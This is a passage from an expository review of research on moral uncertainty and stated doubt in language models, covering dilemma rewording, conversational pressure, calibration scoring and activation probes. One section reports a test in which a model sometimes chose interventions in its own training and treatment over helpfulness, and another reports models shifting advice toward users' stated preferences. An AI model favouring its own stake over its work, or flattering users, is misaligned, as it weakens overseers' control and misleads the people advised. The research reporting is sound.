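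Kwon and colleagues also tried to make the models less certain by using dropout, which randomly switches off some attention weights (the numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones). Developers normally use dropout only in training, but the researchers applied it while the models were answering, at rates of 5% and 10%.

Dropout raised the total entropy. The researchers split this total by scenario rather than by wording, which changes what the two parts mean. The part within scenarios is the average hesitation over a single dilemma. The part between scenarios, which they call mutual information, measures how much the choice depends on the dilemma. A large between-scenario part isn't a defect, since different dilemmas often deserve different answers. Dropout increased the part between scenarios and left the part within them almost unchanged. So on average the models hesitated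 about as much over a given dilemma as before, but their choices became more evenly divided across the whole set and depended more on which dilemma they faced.

At the 10% rate, 24 of the 32 models also moved closer to the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey on the same kind of problem. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from those preferences, for example, fell from 0.70 to 0.55. The paper attributes the improvement to reduced overconfidence. But the improvement accompanied the rise in mutual information, so it isn't evidence that models come closer to people by hesitating more over each case.

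### Retelling the same dilemma

Trolley problems are short and artificial. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether the fault lay with the writer, the other party, both or neither. Another model then rewrote the posts in 11 ways meant to preserve the underlying conflict, and the four models made 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts.

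| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None (the same post again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |

Trivial edits changed the model's choices no more than asking again did. Retelling the post from a different viewpoint changed them much more, even though two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. The change of viewpoint may not account for all of the 24.3%, because these versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary and came with instructions adapted to the new format.

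The researchers also sampled 15 answers to each of 200 unaltered posts. The more a model's verdicts varied on a post, the more often they flipped when the post changed, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model. Posts whose verdicts had an entropy of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a predicted flip rate of 15–25%, compared with 35–55% for posts with an entropy of 0.4. A small net push toward one verdict would produce this pattern, because a slight change to the post could then change the verdict. Some entropy between wordings is therefore a by-product of balance. Wavering can be ruled out altogether only when a model is decisive under every wording but changes sides between them.

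Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question. Cases without a clear culprit may well be closer calls. But blaming the other party was also by far the most common verdict, at 55.6%, so even random changes would flip the rarer verdicts more often.

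Varying the instructions changed verdicts about as often as retelling the post did. On unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, and 22.5% changed when they moved the same instructions to the system prompt (text that sets up the model before the user's message). Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions varied.

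Newer models seem to change their verdicts less often when a scenario is simply reworded. Madur gave five of them ten pairs of reworded scenarios, and each model reached the same verdict on at least nine pairs, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. By contrast, *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons among three small open models. The 78% figure is for the combination of scenario and ethical theory with the most contradictions. The reworded questions also varied the moral tension slightly, so some of the different answers may have been reasonable.

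### Pressure from the conversation

People asking for advice usually add details, raise objections and hint at what they want to hear. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 such conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated user always gave one reason for acting and one against. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated the final advice of all four models from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random variation, so changes in the verdict came almost entirely from changes in the conversation.

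When the user said at the start which option they preferred, the Gemini and GPT models' advice moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's advice showed no significant shift. These averages are small, but the advice in individual cases moved by as much as 1.5 points. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, and giving the reasons in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10–24%. All the models gave more weight to the last reason, mainly when the reasons came in separate messages.

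Talk about the weather left the advice unchanged on average, while a relevant new fact moved it by up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. In one example, a model advised a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the user replied that they had no Wi-Fi and were leaving in two hours. The difference suggests that these reversals didn't come only from closely balanced reasons, since an irrelevant remark might then have caused some of them too. This is encouraging, because a model can't have a conflict of considerations if considerations make no difference to it. But the new facts were designed to count against the model's first answer, and many changed what was practical as well as what was right. The results show that a model can respond to a new reason, but not that an opposing reason was already influencing its first choice.

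### Whether the weights hold still

The sums used so far give each consideration a fixed weight. A model with such weights should rank wrongs consistently. If it treats cruelty as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should treat cruelty as worse than disloyalty. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this on five models, including GPT-5.2. Each model compared seven kinds of moral violation in pairs and chose the worse one each time. It did this at six levels of severity, with the pairs in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

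In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking, whereas coin flips would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400. But the model followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every choice in only eight sets. The researchers also tested whether a model might be switching between several consistent rankings, such as the auditor's and the friend's. Only 13 sets were compatible with that, so such switching can't explain the other 47.

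Presentation order was a bigger problem. For each model and severity level, the researchers compared the rankings from the two orders, and they differed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison for Grok, xAI's model, the top-ranked violation fell to second from bottom. If the pairs follow a fixed sequence, a model that merely favours the option it reads first could produce a tidy ranking, and would then produce the opposite ranking when the sequence is reversed.

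Pooling each model's choices hid these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues did this, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were similar. For three of those four models, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the individual sets of choices. Entropy calculated from pooled choices can mislead in the same way. The models answered without reasoning first, and might have been more consistent if they had reasoned.

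The situation can also change how much weight a model gives each value. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a method called CFProbe to compare ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their answers to 1,440 questions that set one value against another. In the conflict questions, benevolence (care for people close to you) and tradition gained priority in all ten models, while power and conformity lost priority in nine. When the prompt described an emergency and demanded an immediate choice, security gained priority and pleasure lost priority in all ten.

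Asking a model to argue for one side moved its values in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This mostly shows that the models follow instructions, and is little evidence of wavering. Even when the prompt invited criticism of independence or of concern for all people, none of the ten models turned against either value on average. Zhang and colleagues describe their account as strictly behavioural, and another model scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, so the results don't show how much weight each value has inside the models. They are still a reason to keep the setting constant when testing for conflict. For instance, adding a deadline to the fraud case might change how much both the worker's job security and the child count.

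### Steady choices can hide a conflict

Recent models can be very consistent even when the options involve their own treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model chose between "welfare interventions" (changes it had suggested to its own situation, such as a say in its training) and the helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic trains into it. Anthropic asked for each choice 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often an answer differed from the model's most common answer. This flip rate was 8% for Mythos Preview and under 24% for every model tested.

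The figure combines variation within and between wordings. It is also an average over many choices, so the model could have split 92 to 8 on all of them, or split evenly on 16% of them and been consistent on the rest. It doesn't cover changes in the broader framing of the question, which had a large effect. Mythos Preview chose the welfare intervention over a minor act of helpfulness 83% of the time when it was told that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, but 59% of the time when it wasn't. When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, it chose the intervention only 12% of the time.

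A model can have a strong conflict and still rarely flip. At a temperature of 1, a model that flips 8% of the time has a net push of about 2.4 in log-odds toward its usual choice. That push could come from opposing considerations weighted +9 and −6.6, or from a single consideration weighted +2.4. The entropy of the model's choices would be the same in both cases. An internal signal that predicts wavering, such as disagreement between probes for duty and consequences, could also miss strong conflicts that rarely cause flips.

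Halving the child's weight distinguishes a strong conflict from a mild preference, just as it earlier distinguished a close conflict from indifference. The table shows the choice entropy for the three invented cases and for a fourth in which the child has no weight.

| Case | Contributions | Entropy | Entropy after halving the child's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close conflict | +5, −4.8 | 0.99 bits | 0.36 bits |
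| Near indifference | +0.1, −0.1 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Strong conflict, clear winner | +9, −7 | 0.53 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Mild preference, no conflict | +2, 0 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

The last two models behave the same way until the child's situation improves. Then the model in conflict almost stops switching between choices, while the other switches as often as before. Fewer than 100 answers to each version would usually be enough to tell them apart.

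If a model always makes the same choice, the entropy of its choices is already zero and cannot fall, so the researcher has to make the child's situation worse instead. A model with weights of +12 for reporting and −6 for the child recommends reporting almost every time, but would split evenly if the child's weight doubled. A model with weights of +6 and 0 would keep recommending reporting no matter how ill the child was. In practice, nobody can rewrite a story so that exactly one weight doubles. A researcher would need several versions of the child's illness, each in several wordings, along with edits that make no moral difference, to check that the choice changes because of the illness and not the rewriting.

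## Scoring stated doubt when there is no agreed answer

A researcher who has recorded a model's stated doubt and counted its choices still needs a rule for deciding whether the doubt is accurate. For factual questions, the usual rule is calibration, which means that 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the calibration of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence and were right 9.6% of the time.

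A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being informative. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. A model that hedges all its moral advice equally has the same defect.

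The larger problem with the fraud case is that it has no answer key. A researcher could impose one, as *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) did with ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with set answers. The nine models tested matched the key on 50.3% of two-option questions, about what guessing would achieve. To count as well calibrated against that key, a model with this accuracy would have to state about 50% confidence on average, even on questions most people find easy. But *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected new human judgements on 500 items derived from the same collection, and models often agreed with the human majority. The near-chance result may therefore be due more to the key, or to how the questions were asked, than to the models. On contested questions, it would be even harder to tell whether the model was badly calibrated or the key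 was bad.

### Three substitutes for the key

Stated doubt could instead be compared with how often the model makes the same choice, how people divide on the question, or the model's credence that the moral claim is true. These can differ. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model recommends reporting the colleague in all of 20 fresh conversations, 55% of people would report, and the model's credence that reporting is right is 0.6. If the model says it is 60% confident, that figure is 40 points too low on the first comparison, 5 points too high on the second, and exactly right on the third.

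Choice frequency is the easiest of these to measure, and it gives stated confidence a clear meaning. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They developed this idea for factual questions and set contested claims aside, but it also applies to moral questions because it needs no answer key. From a good score, the office worker could infer that the model's stated doubt predicts whether it would change its advice if asked again. The score would not show whether the advice was good or how much weight the model gave to the child.

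The spread of human judgements measures something outside the model. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole to compare the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The best single models, all from OpenAI, were 25 percentage points off on average. Where people were almost evenly divided, the OpenAI models were about 34 points off, because they tended to settle on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

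Those figures compare choices with other choices and don't measure stated doubt. A model that always made the same choice could still correctly output "about half of people would report this". Its doubt would be a useful warning that people disagree, but it would come from knowledge of public opinion rather than from a conflict inside the model. A model that composed its doubt when asked could score well in the same way.

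How divided people are also doesn't show how sure each person is. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured division and certainty separately in 54,827 Reddit judgements of 135 dilemmas. On closely divided dilemmas, the minority was sometimes more certain than the majority and sometimes less. In an experiment, the researchers then told people what share of Reddit users had agreed with them. These people changed sides or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgements, compared with 5.3% in a control group. So people seem to treat disagreement as a reason for doubt, but usually not a strong enough one to change their verdict or lower their confidence. Matching people's verdicts also doesn't mean sharing their reasons. Machidon found that even when the verdicts matched, models differed from people in how much they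 appealed to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

Credence is the closest of the three to what philosophers mean by moral uncertainty, and the hardest to check. To score whether a model's 0.6 was a sound estimate of the chance that reporting is right, someone would need to know which moral claims are true. Choice frequency would not help, because under MacAskill and colleagues' default rule, a model with a credence of 0.6 in reporting and 0.4 in silence, and equal stakes on each side, would choose reporting every time.

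A researcher can check whether the credences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give 0.6 to both "reporting is right" and "reporting is wrong". But consistent credences may be badly mistaken, and even accurate ones can fail to reveal a conflict like Agamemnon's, since he could be certain of both his duties.

### The faithful-calibration score

Recent work on hedging mostly uses the model's own consistency as the target. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score a reply by splitting it into assertions and comparing two numbers for each:

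$$F = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|d_n-c_n\right|.$$

Here *N* is the number of assertions, $d_n$ is how decisively the model words assertion *n*, and $c_n$ is the model's intrinsic confidence in that assertion. Both $d_n$ and $c_n$ run from 0 to 1. A second model rates decisiveness, and its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. The estimate of $c_n$ is the average score of 20 more sampled answers to the same question. An answer scores 1 if it supports the assertion, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither.

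Suppose the model tells the office worker, "I lean towards reporting, but I could easily be wrong," and the judge rates this 0.5 for decisiveness. If all 20 further answers also recommend reporting, the intrinsic confidence is 1 and the score is 1 − |0.5 − 1| = 0.5. If only ten do, the intrinsic confidence is 0.5 and the same sentence scores 1. A blunt "Report it", with a decisiveness of 1, would score 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

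The original reply ("I'm torn. Honesty matters here, but so does the child...") is harder to score. All 20 further answers would probably agree that honesty matters, so that assertion would score close to 1 whether or not the model's verdict changed. Liu and colleagues leave out replies that avoid the question, because they contain no assertion to score. Such replies made up at most 5% of answers in their factual tests, but on a moral dilemma they could be the ones a researcher most wants to score. It would be safer to score only the verdict and decide beforehand what to do with replies that don't give one.

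The average score also needs a baseline. Liu and colleagues average over evenly spaced levels of intrinsic confidence so that questions on which a model is very sure don't dominate. A model that is fully decisive about everything then scores 0.5. A model that words every answer with a decisiveness of exactly 0.5 scores 0.75, because its decisiveness differs from its confidence by 0.25 on average. Its wording carries no information about its confidence, yet it would beat the average of every model in the main comparison, where the best was 0.62. A researcher therefore also has to check that decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

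### Scoring a stated probability

If the model states its doubt as a number, a researcher can score it with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest, on average, for someone who reports the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

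For the fraud case, the researcher could ask the model how likely it is to recommend reporting, then start a fresh conversation and see what it recommends. If it recommends reporting with probability *q* and had predicted *r*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 = q(1-q)+(r-q)^2.$$

An honest prediction gets the lowest expected penalty because the first term on the right-hand side doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *q*. For a model that recommends reporting 70% of the time, the table compares the expected penalties under this rule with those under a rule that uses the plain difference instead of its square.

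| Prediction | Brier penalty | Plain-difference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | about 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The plain-difference rule favours exaggeration because a prediction of 1 scores best under it. The faithful-calibration score also uses plain differences, but avoids this problem by comparing the wording with a frequency instead of a single outcome.

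Even a perfect prediction gives this model a penalty of 0.21, whereas a model that always recommends reporting can get the penalty down to zero. Raw Brier scores therefore favour models with settled choices, and a fair comparison of self-knowledge would subtract $q(1-q)$ first. The same method works for human opinion, if the event is whether a randomly chosen person would report the colleague. Credence in a moral claim can't be scored this way, because there is no event to score it against.

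Some models do well by this measure on questions that have answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

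These scores partly reflect knowledge, since a model that knows more answers can be confidently right more often. They also assess numbers that a model gives when asked, and its unprompted hedges could be much less accurate.

### Whether hedging words track intrinsic confidence

Overall, the evidence suggests that models' stated doubt tracks their confidence only weakly. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on the faithful-calibration score, mostly because they answered decisively even when their answers varied. Using the best of several simple instructions for each question set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Across question sets, a model's average decisiveness bore little relation to its average confidence, with a correlation below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

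Models may use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, but with meanings that people misread. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences where it used that hedge. They then used these averages to predict its confidence in new sentences.

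The dictionary worked fairly well within one set of questions, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model, but the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different set. The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, looked stable across question sets for most models, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges may therefore reflect its confidence much more than whether it chooses "perhaps" or "I think". A dictionary built from trivia questions would be a poor guide to what a model means by "I'm torn".

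Models that reason at length before answering are harder to score, because different ways of measuring their confidence disagree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence from token probabilities, from those probabilities combined with the model's activations, and from repeated sampling of each step. Across whole reasoning traces, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the sampling estimate. Researchers who used only one of these estimates could conclude that hedges track confidence quite well or hardly at all, depending on which they chose.

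A result in the same study favours the "learned manner" explanation of stated doubt. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's decisiveness was 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original, and its traces had more hesitation and self-questioning. Its intrinsic confidence was slightly higher on both reported estimates. The training had apparently given the model a hesitant style without lowering its confidence. Yona and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning models express their confidence better than ordinary ones, so the effect may depend on the training.

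Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with answer keys, such as trivia, science, mathematics and legal reasoning. None of these studies tested whether hedges track confidence on contested moral dilemmas. The same method could be used there, because resampling a model's answers requires no key. Methods for correcting hedges are harder to apply to moral dilemmas. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites an answer with hedges that match its chance of being correct, but this adjustment has to be fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.

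### Fixed tie-breaking habits

A model's stated doubt could perfectly match how often it makes each choice and still miss a conflict. The model might always break ties the same way, so it would look certain even when the considerations were almost balanced. A reply that accurately described that balance would then get a poor score.

Models do have such habits. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes how GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car. It picked whichever option was labeled "A", even after the researchers swapped them. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. The paper interprets "always pick A" as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. In support, it reports that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, made many models' other choices easier to predict. But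 both the money and the car clearly mattered to GPT-4o's choice, so at $3,000 it may have been balancing two real considerations, and the habit of picking "A" doesn't distinguish that from indifference.

Swapping the options exposes a habit tied to the letter "A", but other habits are tied to the wording. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions about whether an item is among someone's top choices when a tie makes this impossible to settle. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time. When that option was removed, nearly all of those answers became "yes". These are logic puzzles, but the same habit on a moral question would show up as entropy between wordings.

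Letting the model avoid choosing also helps, but the result depends on which option it is given. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The models in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study hardly ever chose to flip a coin. "Depends" is an easier answer to give, but it could mean that the model needs more facts to choose.

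A habit tied to the content of the options is the hardest to detect. Suppose the model in close conflict (+5 for honesty, −4.8 for the child) also has a habit of siding with disclosure, which adds +3 whatever the wording of the question. The net push is +3.2, so it recommends reporting 96% of the time. Its faithful-calibration score is 0.54 if it says "I'm torn" (decisiveness 0.5) and 0.96 if it says "Report it" (decisiveness 1). The blunt answer scores higher even though the considerations for honesty and for the child are almost equally strong.

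It is fair to count the habit as another consideration and conclude that a model which nearly always recommends reporting isn't torn about what to recommend. But a single decisiveness score can't also show that the case was a close call on the merits. Yona and colleagues make a similar point about factual hedges, that one confidence figure can't show why a model is unsure.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because a model may split its choices by switching between clear-cut rankings, like the auditor's and the friend's. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models choose inconsistently even when the wording and order are fixed, in ways that random noise around a single ranking can't explain.

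A high choice frequency also doesn't show that a choice is hard to change. Kim and Flanigan looked at answers that matched their key and that the model had given a probability above 0.9. When a prompt claimed that experts or most people favoured the other answer, models changed 41.2% of these answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. The moral answers could have changed more often because there were strong considerations against them, but simple deference would also explain the result. The prompts gave no moral reasons, and across all the moral questions models moved towards the key about as often as away from it.

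Choice frequency therefore measures how settled a choice is under the test's conditions. Changing the considerations can reveal the conflict, even in the invented model with the disclosure habit. Changing the child's weight from −4.8 to −8 would reduce how often that model recommends reporting from 96% to 50%.

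## Looking for competing considerations in the model's activations

Researchers can look for the two considerations in the model's activations without rewriting the fraud case. They would need to find a signal for each one and show that the two signals push the choice in opposite directions. Published studies have so far done parts of this, with different models and kinds of text.

### Probes for duty and for consequences

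In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Weilun Xu, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan trained probes for five ethical frameworks on six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The frameworks were deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. The questions came from ETHICS, the dataset on which Kim and Flanigan's models matched the answer key only about half the time. Each probe read the activations at the last token of a question and gave a probability.

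The researchers then tried each probe on the other frameworks' questions. They reasoned that if a model had only a general sense of good and bad, every probe should transfer about equally well. But a deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue questions, while a commonsense probe was right on 51% of justice questions, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to a single dimension.

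However, the task also differed between frameworks. The utilitarian questions were about which of two scenarios was preferable, the deontological ones about whether a scenario with an excuse should occur, and the virtue ones about whether some behaviour reflected a trait. A probe could fail to transfer just because the task had changed.

This is a bigger problem for measuring conflict, because that requires running two probes on the same text, and at least one of them won't have been trained on that kind of question. The probes gave very confident predictions on unfamiliar frameworks even when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that apparent conflict between two probes might therefore be just misplaced confidence.

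### The conflict score

To measure conflict, the researchers used only the deontology and utilitarianism probes. If these give probabilities $p_d$ and $p_u$, the score is

$$C=|p_d-p_u|\times\min(c_d,c_u),\qquad c=2\,|p-0.5|.$$

Here *c* is a probe's confidence, which is 0 when its output is 0.5 and 1 when its output is 0 or 1. Suppose the duty probe gives 0.9 and the consequence probe gives 0.2. They disagree by 0.7 and their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 also point in opposite directions, but neither probe is confident, and the score is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. (The formula doesn't strictly require opposition. Outputs of 1 and 0.75 point the same way and still score 0.125.)

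This measure would be very useful if the probes were perfect. Suppose one probe read honesty's contribution in the fraud case, the other read the child's contribution, and each converted its contribution *x* into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The invented cases would then score as follows.

| Case | Contributions | Conflict score | Choice entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close conflict | +5, −4.8 | 0.97 | 0.99 bits |
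| Near indifference | +0.1, −0.1 | under 0.01 | 1.00 bits |
| Strong conflict, clear winner | +9, −7 | over 0.99 | 0.53 bits |
| Mild preference, no conflict | +2, 0 | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Unlike choice entropy, the score separates conflict from indifference and from mild preference. It is also almost uncorrelated with entropy across these four cases. So we can't tell whether a measure detects conflict by checking whether it predicts wavering.

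Xu and colleagues nevertheless used wavering to test the score. They sampled 100 scenarios from the highest-scoring quarter and 100 from the lowest, and collected ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.2. Higher scores went with higher choice entropy in all three models they report.

| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation | 95% interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 13% |
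| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 10% |

The link appeared in models from three developers, which is encouraging. But these figures probably overstate its strength, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, only 62 of the 200 scenarios passed a filter for usable answers, even though fewer than 5% of the answers lacked a clear choice. If the scenarios removed by the filter were unusual, the correlation could be too high or too low.

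The correlation is a little lower in Llama than in Mistral, but the intervals overlap far too much to support a difference. The paper relies on this difference when it suggests that heavy alignment training may hide conflict in Llama without resolving it. Nearly half of Llama's scenarios had a conflict score of zero, and which ones counted as low-conflict depended on the probes' training data. When the researchers retrained the probes on resampled data, the new scores correlated with the earlier ones at about 0.76, but the old and new low-conflict groups shared only 29% of their combined scenarios.

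### How the probes failed their checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran three more checks and reported poor results. First, they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' readings of the two versions were only weakly correlated, so the probes were partly responding to words that happened to be typical of each framework's questions. Rewording could easily remove an apparent conflict. In the worked example, if it moved the consequence probe from 0.2 to 0.8, the score would fall from 0.42 to 0.06.

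They also steered the models along the directions the probes had found. This changed whether a model preferred the option labelled A or B, but it didn't improve its ethical accuracy. Accuracy is a slightly odd measure here, since strengthening a duty signal should make answers more duty-based, not necessarily more correct. But a change in which letter the model prefers doesn't mean its answers became more duty-based either.

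The design of the utilitarian questions may explain this result. Xu and colleagues randomly placed the more pleasant scenario in position A or B so that the probe couldn't use position as a shortcut. But they trained the probe to predict whether the pleasant scenario was in position A, so a successful probe could be detecting a signal that the answer is A. Such a signal is likely to be strong in the activations used for the conflict score, which come from 90% of the way through the model, just before it answers. When this probe and one trained on whether an excuse makes a scenario acceptable give conflicting results, the reason may be that they measure different things.

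The remaining check concerned difficulty. Long or ambiguous scenarios might make the probes disagree and also make the model waver, without either causing the other. A partial correlation estimates what is left of a link after accounting for a third variable. If *C* is the conflict score, *H* is choice entropy and *z* is difficulty, it is

$$r_{CH\cdot z}=\frac{r_{CH}-r_{Cz}\,r_{Hz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Cz}^2)(1-r_{Hz}^2)}}.$$

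Xu and colleagues haven't published the correlation between the score and entropy after controlling for difficulty. For Mistral, the correlation without that control is 0.362. If a measure of difficulty correlated at 0.6 with both the score and entropy, controlling for it would reduce this to 0.003. If the measure correlated at 0.4 with both, the correlation would fall to 0.24.

The paper proposes two controls for difficulty, perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model, and the logit margin, which is the gap between the two options' scores. Perplexity is a reasonable choice. The logit margin is not a fair control because it is the net push on the decision, and close conflicts cause wavering by making that push small. Controlling for it would tend to erase the link between conflict and wavering even if the conflict were real. It would be the right control for testing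 whether the probes predict wavering better than the model's output probabilities do.

The conflict score is therefore weak evidence that duty and consequences were competing inside these models. The probes picked up something that weakly predicts wavering, but it may have been the wording, the answer's position or the difficulty of the scenario.

### The geometry of dilemmas

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson examined how language models internally represent texts about moral dilemmas. The study used three small base models (models without assistant training) from the research institute Ai2. Its moral categories came from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

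Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of these values to distinguish sentences involving it from matched neutral sentences. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The six values form 15 pairs, and for each pair Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 short dilemmas, each with a neutral counterpart. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would leave the patient in agony for hours more. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a separate probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from the neutral text, which gave 15 dilemma directions.

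The next step was to see how much of each dilemma direction came from its two component values. Their two directions span a plane. If the dilemma direction has a length of 1, its overlap with that plane is

$$S=\lVert\text{projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane}\rVert^2.$$

*S* can be pictured using a one-metre stick held over a table and lit from directly above. *S* is the square of the shadow's length in metres, so it is 1 if the stick is horizontal and 0 if it is vertical.

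At each dilemma's best layer, the average overlap was 0.118, equivalent to a shadow of about 34 centimetres and an angle of about 70 degrees from the table. The overlap with planes for two unrelated values was 0.044, and for a random direction it would be about 0.001. Picking the best layer inflates the result, but the gap remained when Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all layers (0.091 against 0.039). Dilemmas that shared a value also had more similar directions than dilemmas that didn't. So these models' activations contain some information about which values a dilemma involves.

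The paper goes further and concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". One reason it gives is that the two component values contributed about equally to the overlap, with the first value's share averaging 0.486. The other is that about 88% of each dilemma direction lay outside the plane, which the paper attributes to features of conflict, such as the framing of a trade-off.

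The measurement doesn't show that the 88% is tension, though. The probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the 88% could include anything else that differed between the two. One such difference is style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the single-value sentences were plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction within the space of the six values, the dilemmas stopped clustering separately from the single values. Reblitz-Richardson says style probably drives that separation.

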